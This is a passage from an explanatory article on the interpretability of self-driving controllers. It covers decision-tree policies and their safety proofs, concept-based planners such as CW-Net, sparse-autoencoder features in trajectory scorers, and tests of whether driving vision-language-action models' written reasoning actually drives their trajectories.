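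The search becomes slow as problems grow. Within two hours, the solver proved that its tree was the best possible for only seven of the 13 problems. In noughts and crosses, which has 2,424 states, the best tree it had found after two hours scored 0.43, while VIPER's scored 0.80. The method doesn't directly apply to highway driving, which has continuous distances and speeds and no complete table of what other drivers will do. Vos and Verwer also describe a compromise that Likmeta and co-workers used for driving in 2020. People fix the tree's structure and the features it tests, and training adjusts the remaining parameters.

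### What a safety proof covers

Software can also check a readable controller more easily. The simplest checks cover single decisions. Suppose a leaf of a decision tree applies when the gap is under 10 metres and the speed is between 0 and 15 metres per second, and it sets the acceleration to 0.05 × gap − 0.1 × speed + 0.5. Because the formula is linear, its maximum is at a corner of this region, where the gap is 10 and the speed is 0, so the acceleration never exceeds 1 m/s² in this leaf. Paleja and colleagues (2023) show that the time needed to repeat this check for the whole tree grows in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of features. For neural networks, the time needed for an exact check can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

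Proving that a car won't hit anything takes more than a limit on its acceleration, because collisions depend on a whole sequence of decisions and on how the car and its surroundings respond. In *Can you trust your autonomous car?*, Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021) seek this stronger guarantee. They first train a neural policy by reinforcement learning, with safety distances built into the problem, and then extract a decision tree by a procedure designed to preserve safety. They report that the tree is safer than the original network. They also prove that the policy avoids all catastrophic events, but only for linearized dynamics, in which straight-line approximations replace the true equations of motion.

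Because the tree replaces the network, differences between the two no longer undermine the proof as they did in the *Pong* example, but the model of the world is still uncertain.

In *Safety verification of decision-tree policies in continuous time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) list what such a proof has to take as given. It needs a set of starting situations and an equation ẋ = f(x, u) for how the situation x changes under the action u. It also needs the control period τ, because the tree reads the situation only every τ seconds and holds its action in between.

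An invented example shows how much depends on these assumptions. A car starts more than 40 metres from a stopped lorry and approaches it at no more than 20 metres per second. The car measures the gap every 0.1 seconds, and its decision tree has a single test, which makes it brake at 6 m/s² if the gap is at most 40 metres and hold its speed otherwise. In the worst case, the gap is just over 40 metres at one reading, so the car travels another 2 metres before it brakes. It then needs 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop and has 38, so it always stops at least 4.7 metres short of the lorry.

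The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply in some situations, even though the tree still follows its rule. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres to stop. If the sensors overestimate the gap by 5 metres, the car has only 33 metres for braking. The proof also doesn't cover a lorry that pulls out 25 metres ahead, because that isn't one of the starting situations.

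More realistic equations make the proof harder. It typically has to show that the system reaches a goal within a set time and avoids all error states on the way. Schilling (2024), in *To safe AI control systems in three steps*, notes that this problem is undecidable for nonlinear dynamics, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Linearizing the dynamics makes the problem more manageable, but a guarantee for the real car then also needs a limit on how far its motion can differ from the approximation, and the difference is large when the tyres start to slide. Other road users are an even harder part of f, because the modeller has to assume how sharply they might brake or swerve.

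### When can a person follow the tree?

A model is simulatable if a person can work out its predictions by hand in a reasonable time. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) use this standard to criticize VIPER in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a person can always list the rules that led one of VIPER's trees to an action, but cannot do the computations of a deep tree by hand.

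The two common measures of a decision tree's size are depth and the number of leaves. Depth is the largest number of tests on any path, so it limits the work of tracing one decision. The number of leaves is the number of separate cases someone must know to understand the whole policy. A full tree of depth d has 2ᵈ leaves, so a tree of depth 3 has 8 leaves and a tree of depth 10 has 1,024, although tracing one decision in the deeper tree takes only ten tests.

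There is no agreed limit on how large a decision tree can be and still be interpretable. *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, a bachelor's thesis (Polenciuc, 2025), treats trees with up to 8 leaves as fully auditable, those with up to 32 as manageable, and those with up to 1,024 as transparent but hard to audit. The 16-leaf driving trees are manageable by this scale. In its experiments, however, compact trees performed much worse than large ensembles of trees at controlling simulated walking and running robots.

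Unfamiliar features can make even a small tree hard to follow. On the single-lane ring, the ICCT takes 44 inputs, the position and speed of each of the 22 vehicles. A reader can easily check whether vehicle 14 is past a certain point on the track but may not understand why that should make the car slow down. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the outputs, since a steering angle may mean little to a passenger.

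The 2022 paper only planned a user study. The 2023 paper reports one in which 34 participants used a model and a set of inputs to calculate the acceleration and lane change. They were more accurate and much faster with a tree, or with the same tree written out as a paragraph, than with a neural network, and they rated both forms as more interpretable. Neither practice nor a picture of the traffic improved their results. The study is good evidence that people can simulate these trees, but the comparison was very easy to win because a network's output is so hard to calculate by hand. The study also didn't test whether participants could predict how a drive would unfold or spot a dangerous rule.

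Polenciuc's trees show that a policy's behaviour can be hard to predict even when every test in it is visible. The trees took as input the robot's state and a target for the total reward still to be earned. Changing this target altered the robots' behaviour in ways that were hard to foresee.

Kohler and colleagues make small trees more capable by allowing tests on the difference between two features, such as an object's present and previous position. They then convert each tree into a short Python program. With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat the original networks in six of eight Atari games, but they failed to control two walking and hopping robots. (At equal size, VIPER's weighting of states gave no advantage over DAgger in *Pong*, contrary to what its inventors found in their own version of the game.)

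A controller written as a readable program can also be corrected by hand. The program for *Pong* used the opponent's vertical position in one of its six tests, because in training this was almost perfectly correlated with the height of the ball. Such a policy can fail when the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Being readable hadn't stopped the policy from learning the wrong cue, but it made the cue easy to see and remove. The researchers replaced the opponent's position with the ball's in that test, which prevented the drop in performance without retraining.

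### Somebody has to supply the gap

All these controllers start from clean, structured inputs. On I-94, the simulator gave the tree 19 error-free numbers: the car's progress, speed and lane, and the distance and speed of the nearest vehicle ahead and behind in each of the four lanes. Kohler and colleagues likewise took object positions from the game's memory instead of its images.

A decision tree could test the pixels of a camera image directly, but a rule such as "pixel 40,112 is brighter than 0.6" explains nothing. In practice, a neural network would have to turn the images into distances and speeds, and the tree would explain only how those values lead to a driving decision.

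The list of inputs also limits what the policy can respond to. Kohler and colleagues point out that in one of the Atari games, an agent can't respond to its oxygen supply if the oxygen level isn't among its features. Similarly, a driving tree that receives only gaps and speeds can't slow down for a child looking at a ball in the road, however well it was trained.

Paleja and colleagues came closest to a physical test, using 14 laboratory robots on a figure-of-eight track. A decision tree controlled one robot while a screen highlighted the conditions it was checking. Neither of their papers reports a tree that drove from camera images or controlled a full-size car. Vos and Verwer worked only with small mathematical models, and Kohler and colleagues only with games and simulations. Other groups may have gone further, but these studies don't show that a learned tree can drive on a public road.

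## Do concepts inside a neural planner explain its decisions?

A neural planner computes with unnamed internal numbers, often hundreds of them, whereas a decision tree tests named quantities. Researchers can make the planner represent each situation using concepts that people have chosen and labelled beforehand, or they can search its internal numbers for recurring patterns and try to name them afterwards.

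### A planner that decides through named concepts

Kenny and colleagues, from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, used labelled concepts in their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which they described in a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature* in September 2026. They built it into an existing neural planner that proposes several candidate trajectories and scores each one. For a situation s and a candidate τᵢ, the original planner computes

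h = H(s)

zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ)

rᵢ = R(zᵢ)

H condenses the scene into a list of numbers h, E combines h with the candidate trajectory into another list zᵢ, and R turns zᵢ into a score rᵢ. The car follows the trajectory with the highest score. CW-Net removes R and puts two new parts in its place:

ĉᵢ = C(zᵢ)

rᵢ = R′(ĉᵢ)

C is a classifier that estimates how strongly each concept applies, for example "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". R′ is a new scorer that receives only these estimates. Because C takes zᵢ as input, each candidate trajectory has its own concept values.

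The rest of the planner stays frozen, so training changes only C and R′. It has two targets. The concept values should match human labels, and the new scores should lead to the same choices as the original planner's. For a yes-or-no concept, the loss on the first target is the binary cross-entropy

−[c · log ĉ + (1 − c) · log(1 − ĉ)]

where c is 1 if the label applies and 0 if it doesn't. An estimate of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the label applies and 2.30 if it doesn't. According to Zewe, the training data held 130 million examples of scenes, each with several labelled concepts.

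The preprint also describes a parallel version, in which R still does the scoring and C only reads zᵢ alongside it. The car drives exactly as before, but the concept values don't affect its decisions. CW-Net is designed so that they do, which means its driving no longer exactly matches the original planner's.

The Prototype-Wrapper Network (2023), an earlier design from the same line of research, made an agent choose its actions by comparing the current situation with examples that people had picked. An example of a left turn shows a whole scene, so the reader has to guess which part of it mattered. Named concepts avoid this problem. Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) had already used concepts for driving in *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock*. They predicted steering and gap-keeping commands from a layer of readable concepts, partly to tell whether a driver changed the gap in response to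 the scene or because the driver's preference had changed. Their model performed about as well as one with unnamed features.

### Good driving from poor concepts

Replacing the scorer hardly changed the driving. The preprint compares CW-Net with the original planner on 2,986 nuPlan scenarios. In lane following, both avoided at-fault collisions in 90.9% of scenarios. When the car started from a standstill, CW-Net avoided them in 80.7% and the original planner in 80.3%. Nearly all the measures differ by less than 1%. The largest difference, 1.3%, favours CW-Net and is in one measure of distance from the human driver's path. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's account of the *Nature* article, also puts the difference below 1%.

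The concepts were much less impressive. On held-out data, the preprint reports an average accuracy of 54%, precision of 23% and recall of 77%. With a precision of 23%, more than three in four of the scenes that C flags with a concept don't have that label. The averages hide large differences:

| Concept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 73% | 93% |
| Intersection (first dataset) | 42% | 61% |
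| Approaching stopped vehicle | 20% | 89% |
| Close to another vehicle | 10% | 81% |
| Pedestrian | 3% | 84% |
| Close to cyclist | 0% | 42% |

The 54% is probably not accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of correct answers. For all 13 concepts with a full set of figures, the listed accuracy equals the average of precision and recall, to within rounding, which ordinary accuracy would not. Precision and recall are therefore the safer guide. Zewe describes the concepts in the *Nature* version as accurate but gives no figures for them.

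Kenny and colleagues regard the weak concepts as useful because they may show what the planner fails to distinguish. But a poor value for cyclists could also mean that C had too few labelled examples to learn from, even if zᵢ contains everything needed to recognize a cyclist. Scores on held-out data also don't carry over reliably to a real car. "Slow" had the best score in the table, yet according to the preprint, the test vehicle predicted it poorly.

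R′ can reproduce the original planner's driving even though its only inputs are so unreliable. Either the driving decisions depend little on what these labels describe, or the concept values contain information besides the labelled concepts.

### Three stops and a fourth

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net on a real Motional vehicle with a safety driver, who could compare the car's behaviour with the concept values. They analysed three surprising events in detail.

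In one case, the car stopped unexpectedly near parked vehicles, and the explanation was "close to another vehicle". The explanation may well be right, but a high value for that concept is weak evidence for it, because the concept's precision was 10% on held-out data and, according to the preprint, the car had a large bias towards predicting it.

In another case, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after researchers removed it. CW-Net showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no such vehicle was there. Tomov calls this a hallucination based on past training data. The explanation corrected the driver's belief and made the next stop easier to predict, but it didn't identify what in the scene had raised the value. The cause could have been a wall, a road marking or a reflection, and an engineer would need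 to know which to fix the fault.

In the third event, the car correctly stopped for a cyclist while the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low. The safety driver took this as a warning and became more careful around cyclists. Later analysis confirmed that the safety backup had braked the car, and Zewe reports that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have ended in a collision. The warning was correct in this case, but the cyclist concept has a precision of about zero and is almost uninformative in general, so it took the later analysis to establish what had happened.

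The preprint also reports an online study with 120 people, one of whom failed the attention checks. Participants watched videos of the three events and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken first idea of what was happening. Half saw CW-Net's explanation, while the others read only that the car had learned to drive from human demonstrations. Average agreement was 3.37 with the explanation and 5.46 without it.

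Participants had originally seen a fourth event, in which the car braked with nothing in its way and the explanation was again "approaching stopped vehicle". Kenny and colleagues later found that the braking came from a failure in the trajectory generator, which proposes the candidates, and not from the concept. They left this event out of the results, but mention that the explanation had significantly shifted people's opinions there too. The study therefore measures how well an explanation gets people to abandon one belief, whether or not the explanation is correct. Kenny and colleagues point out that the explanation led them to the fault in the generator. A better test is whether people can predict what the car will do next. Zewe reports that participants in larger online studies, which used real driving situations from Las Vegas, did this significantly better with CW-Net's explanations.

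### What "causally faithful" covers

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the final decision-making part acts only on the concepts: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". This is partly true by construction, since R′ has no other input. Anyone can therefore change one concept value, hold the others fixed and calculate the new score exactly, which isn't possible with the parallel version or a surrogate fitted from outside.

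A high concept value may still have had no effect on the choice. Suppose R′ is a weighted sum with a weight of −3 for "approaching stopped vehicle" and +2 for "slow", and the car has two candidates:

| | Stopped vehicle | Slow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Continue | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

When the car brakes, a display would show "approaching stopped vehicle" at 80%. But this concept doesn't affect the choice, because it lowers the scores for braking and continuing by the same 2.4. If its value were zero, braking would score 1.8 and continuing 0.2, and braking would win by the same margin. The car brakes because the two trajectories differ in "slow". The stopped vehicle would have affected the choice if its value had been 0.8 for continuing and 0.2 for braking. An explanation of a choice has to compare the chosen trajectory with the rejected ones, and a list of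 concept values for the chosen one doesn't do that.

R′ also chooses only among the candidates it receives. If a failing generator proposes only braking, the car will brake whatever the concept values are. The generator caused the needless braking in the fourth video, and the backup system, which comes after the planner, caused the stop for the cyclist. Causal faithfulness holds for the step from concept values to scores, and both faults occurred outside that step.

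The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the concepts are named correctly. It would still hold if somebody swapped the names "close to cyclist" and "intersection" on the display, since the scores depend only on the numbers. A number matches its name only to the extent that the concept predictions are accurate. When 80% of the scenes flagged as "approaching stopped vehicle" don't have that label, "the car braked because it was approaching a stopped vehicle" mostly means that it braked because a certain number was high.

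### When a concept value carries more than its label

A concept value can also contain information unrelated to its label, which researchers call leakage. They have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts from an input and then predict an answer from those concepts. CW-Net has this structure, with a trajectory score as the answer.

Suppose that whenever a stopped vehicle is ahead, C gives "approaching stopped vehicle" a value of 0.98 if the traffic light is red and 0.96 if it is green. A passenger would read both as "yes", but R′ receives the exact numbers and can learn to treat 0.98 as a red light. Training C and R′ together may well produce this code. The difference between 0.96 and 0.98 changes the loss for matching the label by only 0.02, while the loss for matching the original planner's choices falls considerably once R′ can distinguish red from green.

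Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the usual definitions in terms of mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true label of a concept and Ĉᵢ the model's internal value for it. Information about another concept Cⱼ leaks if

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

In the example, suppose half the lights are red, regardless of whether there is a stopped vehicle. Among scenes with a stopped vehicle, the true label then carries 0 bits of information about the light, while the concept value determines whether the light is red and so carries 1 bit. Task leakage is defined the same way, with the final answer Y in place of Cⱼ. In a planner, task leakage would mean that a concept value partly encodes which trajectory to choose.

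Leakage would explain how CW-Net drives so well with such weak concepts. However, some of the concepts, such as left, right and slow, describe the trajectory itself, and these may be enough to rank most candidates without leakage. Rounding every concept value to yes or no and driving again would help distinguish these explanations. If the driving got much worse, R′ had been relying on the exact values, though some of the loss could come from removing legitimate information about uncertainty.

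Most researchers want to remove leakage, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that models often need it because the labelled concepts almost never fully describe what matters for the answer. Formally, I(Y; X | C) > 0, which means that the input X still contains information about the answer Y once all the concepts C are known. A strict bottleneck discards that information, which lowers accuracy.

One experiment used bird photographs with only 22 labelled concepts. A strict model, which predicted the species from the concepts alone, was right 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model had another 500 unlabelled values next to the concepts and reached 73.3%, although it recognized the concepts themselves about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga trained the hybrid with an additional loss:

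L_int = average of L(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Here g turns the input x into concept values and any extra values, C := c means that the true concepts replace the predicted ones, f predicts the answer, and L measures the error. The model learns to use the concepts because this loss is lower when it answers correctly with concepts filled in by hand. The hybrid trained with this loss gave better answers as the researcher corrected more concepts, while some other leaky models trained without it barely responded to corrections.

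The hybrid also seemed to use the concepts much as the strict model did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five values with the largest weights in each model. The two lists shared 4.3 entries on average, compared with 4.5 for two strict models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.0.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can respond properly to its named concepts, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to know why the model made a particular decision. On at least a quarter of the test photographs, the hybrid was right and the strict model was wrong. The hybrid must have used information that the labelled concepts did not give the strict model. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial but replies that they are still useful. That seems right for a safety driver who needs a rough idea of what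 the car is responding to. An investigator would want to know whether information outside the named concepts determined the car's decision in the crash.

The same test would suit CW-Net. An engineer could set "close to cyclist" to 1 by hand, leave the other values alone and see whether slower or wider trajectories score higher. If nothing changes, the planner isn't using the concept in the way its name suggests.

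Even when concepts have accurate values and no leakage, they can influence a decision through spurious correlations. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) criticizes existing concept models for failing to separate these correlations from real causes, and proposes arranging the concepts according to a causal model of the world. That might produce a better planner, but an explanation of an existing planner should still show its spurious connections, because the planner uses them.

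### Finding features without labels

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) used no concept labels to study two end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPad, which also score candidate trajectories. From each planner, they took x, the list of numbers that describes one trajectory in its scene just before scoring. It corresponds to zᵢ in CW-Net.

Single numbers in such a list are hard to name because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A network can represent more features than it has numbers by giving each feature its own direction, a particular pattern across many numbers. Dictionary learning tries to recover these directions. It looks for a dictionary D, a table with one direction per feature, and a list z of feature strengths such that

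x ≈ D · z

with most entries of z at zero. For example, let x be (2, 2), and let the dictionary contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). One can write x as 2 times the first direction plus 2 times the second, or as about 2.8 times the third. The requirement of few active features favours the third direction. If (0.71, 0.71) is the pattern the network uses for a car ahead, the description with one feature is also the more meaningful one.

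A sparse autoencoder learns both the dictionary and an encoder E that calculates z from x. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error

‖x − D · E(x)‖²

and a simple rule keeps z sparse: only the k largest entries survive, and the rest become zero. Motzkus and Bernhard chose a version with 256 features, of which up to 64 are active at once. In larger dictionaries, information about the car's own speed and acceleration was spread over more features. There was also a greater danger that features would memorize individual scenes, since the dataset, NAVSIM, contains many moments from the same drives.

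The reconstruction explained 99.5% of the variance in x. When the researchers fed the reconstruction to the GTRS scorer in place of x, its overall driving score fell from 0.524 to 0.496. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, rule-following and progress. The 0.5% of variance that the autoencoder lost therefore affected driving, and the features describe a slightly worse planner than the original.

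### Giving the features names

The autoencoder returns numbered features, and people have to work out what each one means. Motzkus and Bernhard mainly did this by collecting the scenes in which a feature was strongest and looking for what those scenes had in common. They also grouped features that tended to be active together. One group responded to intersections and lane markings, another to straight roads, and several features responded to a car ahead, varying with its distance, type and colour.

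Heat maps that trace a feature's contribution to a score back to the pixels of the camera image provide further evidence. In one scene, two features picked out the car ahead in images from two different moments, which the planner receives side by side. Another feature responded to yellow road markings at left turns. It was strongly active because a left turn was possible, but it counted against the planned trajectory, which went straight. A feature's strength can therefore differ greatly from its contribution to the decision.

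Removing whole inputs gave the clearest result. When the researchers removed the backward-facing camera from the iPad planner, no feature changed, and they found no measurable influence on the output. The planner didn't use its rear camera before changing lanes, although a passenger might well assume that it would.

The features' names are much less certain. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that the heat maps can mislead, particularly for features that represent lighting, weather or the car's own speed, and that some features have no clear meaning. Even if a feature's ten strongest scenes all show a car ahead, that is little evidence of what the feature represents in the thousands of scenes where it is moderately active, and the planner uses the feature in those scenes too.

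### From features to scores

GTRS has separate outputs, called heads, for different aspects of a trajectory, including collisions, staying on the road, progress and obeying traffic lights. To find out which features influence which head, Motzkus and Bernhard used activation patching. They replaced the strength zᵢ of one feature with its average z̄ᵢ over the dataset, left all the other features as they were, and ran the scorer again. The influence of feature i on head h is the average size of the change:

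average of | f_h(z) − f_h(z with zᵢ set to z̄ᵢ) |

This is an intervention on an internal variable instead of the scene. To avoid running it for every feature, they first estimated the change with attribution patching, which multiplies the slope of the head's output by the distance to the average:

(∂f_h / ∂zᵢ) · (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

The estimate is quick but assumes that the slope stays the same. Suppose a head's output is zᵢ², where the feature's strength zᵢ is 0.8 and its average is 0.2. The slope at 0.8 is 1.6, so the estimated change is 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, while the true change is 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60. Motzkus and Bernhard therefore used the estimate only to choose candidates and measured those exactly. This selection could still miss a feature whose estimate is much too low.

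They applied this to the features for a car ahead and found that these influenced every head. For trajectories likely to hit that car, the features' influence on the collision heads was much stronger, as it should be.

One of these features, number 58, also influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data. A car close in front often means a junction or a queue at a light, so the planner has learned to use the car as a sign of the light. This is plausible, but patching can't confirm it. Patching shows that feature 58 affects the traffic-light head, but the name "car ahead" comes from looking at examples. The feature may also respond partly to junctions or red lights, in which case the head would be using information about the light itself. That would again be leakage, this time in a feature that nobody labelled. Espinosa Zarlenga also makes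 this connection, describing a feature that responds to only one concept as one without leakage.

Editing images could show whether feature 58, named "car ahead", also responds to the colour of the traffic light. An engineer would change the light from green to red and leave the car in front. If the feature's activation stays the same, it doesn't carry the colour of the light. If the activation rises, the name "car ahead" is incomplete.

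### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard also changed how GTRS drives by permanently setting three of the features, numbers 59, 71 and 177, to zero. Number 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and the other two were closely correlated with it. The table compares the planner before and after the change, with the autoencoder in place both times. Higher is better in every row.

| Measure | Before | After |
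|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The new score is also better than the 0.524 of the original planner without an autoencoder. In most of the examples, the edit replaces risky trajectories that cover a lot of ground with more moderate ones that keep to the lane. The car makes about 16% less progress, so one effect of the edit is more cautious driving.

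It is uncertain how much of the gain would remain on new scenes. Motzkus and Bernhard measured it on NAVSIM's evaluation data but don't state which data they used to choose the features. If they used the same scenes for both, they probably overestimated the gain, because the features that do the most harm in one set of scenes partly do so by chance. Choosing three of the 256 features by their influence on the heads reduces this bias far more than trying all of the roughly 2.8 million combinations would, but doesn't eliminate it.

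The scores of the other autoencoders give another reason for caution. With nothing removed, five versions of the same type, differing only in the number of features and how many can be active, scored between 0.418 and 0.552. That range of 0.134 is wider than the gain of 0.096. Inserting the largest version raised the score 0.028 above the original planner's, so a change to the scorer's input can improve the score even if no harmful concept has been found. Still, 0.593 is higher than any of the five scores. The comparison is imperfect because the autoencoders differ in size. Training several of the same size from different starting points would show how much the score varies by chance.

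Repeatedly removing three random features as a control would be even more informative. If this almost never raised the score by 0.096, the choice of the original three must have mattered. The paper reports no such control. It also describes improved closed-loop behaviour, although it classes NAVSIM as an open-loop benchmark, so a closed-loop test of the cautious version is still missing.

Even if the gain is real, it doesn't explain what was wrong with the planner. Motzkus and Bernhard identify features 59, 71 and 177 by their effects on the scores, without saying what any of them represents in a street scene. An engineer could remove these features and make the car drive more carefully without knowing which situations had led it to drive recklessly before.

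## Does a driving model's written reasoning explain its trajectory?

A driving vision-language-action (VLA) model writes explanations in ordinary language, so nobody has to name its internal features. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, an openly released model with 10 billion parameters, writes a one-sentence explanation (for example, that it will slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking) and plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. In 2018, before these models existed, Jinkyu Kim and co-workers published a captioning system that gave reasons for a car's actions.

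### How the model produces text and a trajectory

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe the process in two steps. Let x be everything the model receives: camera images, the car's recent motion and any instructions. The model draws a text c and then a trajectory a:

c ~ p(c | x)

a ~ p(a | c, x)

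The second step receives both x and the text c, so a model can learn to use the text or to rely only on x.

Driving models differ in whether and how their written reasoning can affect the trajectory. AutoVLA generates the reasoning and the trajectory as one sequence. Each trajectory token stands for a short movement, and the model chooses it with all the earlier text in context. In the Alpamayo models, a language model writes the reasoning, and a separate module turns random noise into a trajectory step by step, using the language model's internal values for the images and the text. ORION's planner uses a planning token, a list of numbers that the language model produces, rather than the written words. OmniDrive's planner receives no input from the written reasoning, so editing the text could not change the trajectory.

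The training texts also matter. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes how to make them from recorded drives. Software first works out what the car did from three seconds before a given moment to six seconds after it. Because the same motion can have several causes, the software then looks for reasons in the scene that would fit the action and keeps the most consistent one. The resulting text is a guess, made after the drive, about why a human driver acted. A model trained on such texts learns to write plausible reasons for good driving, but the texts don't describe what the model's own trajectory depends on.

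### The decoupling hypothesis

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the reasoning in such models is a by-product. Its decoupling hypothesis is that the models learn to plan from the car's speed, past path and navigation goal, and make little use of the images or their own reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained several versions of one model on about 50,000 nuPlan samples, withholding different information from each version. The table gives each version's driving score over three seconds, out of 100.

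| What the model used | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, motion and route | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and route only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and written reasoning | 54.6 | 79.2 |

A model that could not see the road scored as well as one that could. This result partly reflects the test, since a car's speed and heading largely determine where it will be in three seconds. Manalu and colleagues also object that comparing separately trained models shows whether learning to reason improves planning, but not whether a particular model uses the text it has written.

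Song and colleagues also ran tests on a single trained model. When they replaced the decision in its text with an incompatible one from another scene, the closed-loop score fell from 92.4 to 92.2. The trajectories may have changed more than the score suggests, because different paths can earn the same score. They got a stronger result from a version with additional reinforcement learning, by mirroring the sideways part of the car's recent path so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre switched sides, but the text still gave correct reasoning for the original direction. They found this contradiction in every sample they inspected.

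### Rewriting the reasons

The KAIST study by Manalu and colleagues edits the text of four released models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-1.5 and its predecessor Alpamayo-R1. The researchers let a model write its reasoning, changed the text, and had the model produce a trajectory from the changed text and the original images. They made five kinds of edit:

- deleting the text;
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length;
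- swapping in the decision from another scene;
- having a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right";
- negating the decision with a fixed template, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the path is clear.

A trajectory may shift slightly after any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. The researchers therefore also had a language model paraphrase each text, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

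effect of edit = D(a_edit, a_original) − D(a_paraphrase, a_original)

D is the average distance between corresponding points on two trajectories. If a negation moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres.

The table gives the effect of each edit as a share of how far the model's trajectory moved when its cameras were blanked. The scenes came from DriveLM (799 scenes) and NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset (349).

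| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 3.28 m |

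AutoVLA and ORION respond more to losing their written reasoning than to a change in its meaning. ORION's text affects its driving, but not through its meaning. Reversing the decision in the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) inserted a text that shortened ORION's planned path by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated over and over, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

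Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse pattern. All three edits that change the decision move its trajectory, but deleting the sentence has little more effect than paraphrasing it. Only a false sentence likely makes a difference because the images already contain whatever a true one would add.

Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak even here, because the largest effect is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh because blanking the cameras removes nearly all of the model's information about the road. One misleading sentence could matter a great deal and still have a much smaller effect. In absolute terms, the rewritten decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 0.64 metres on average and its endpoint by 2.09 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane.

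### Agreement without dependence

The researchers also checked whether unedited texts match their trajectories. In scenes where AutoVLA's text described an upcoming move to the left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. The trajectory ended on the described side in only 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about the rate expected by chance.

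So the model whose text agrees best with its trajectory hardly changes that trajectory when the text gives a different decision. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, so its text and trajectory could agree because both follow that instruction, even if neither affects the other. Their agreement is an association, and it doesn't show how the trajectory would respond to an intervention on the text. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that ORION's text usually matched its changes of speed, while Alpamayo-1.5's text matched less often but had more influence.

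However, the figures for the Alpamayo models probably exaggerate the mismatch. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, point out that a car following a bend can seem to change lanes when judged from its coordinates alone. If a car nudges left within its lane on a road that curves right, it will still end up to the right of where it started, and the test by Manalu and colleagues would count that as a contradiction.

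Yu and colleagues judged 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's outputs by hand. A third of the sentences were unreliable, mostly because they described something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Sentences about following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but those about changing lanes in only 16 of 42. Of the 100 reliable sentences, 74 matched the trajectory, but many of these sentences concerned routine driving, and a statement that the car will keep its lane is rarely wrong.

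### Removing the object that the model named

A model's written reasoning can also fail as an explanation by citing something that has no bearing on the decision. Manalu and colleagues tested for this by erasing the object that a model had named as its reason. Software located the object in every camera view and frame, people corrected the outlines, and an image model filled in the background and removed shadows and reflections. The researchers discarded scenes with visible traces of the object, though even a clean edit has limits as a test. The remaining scenes covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The researchers did not run this test on ORION.

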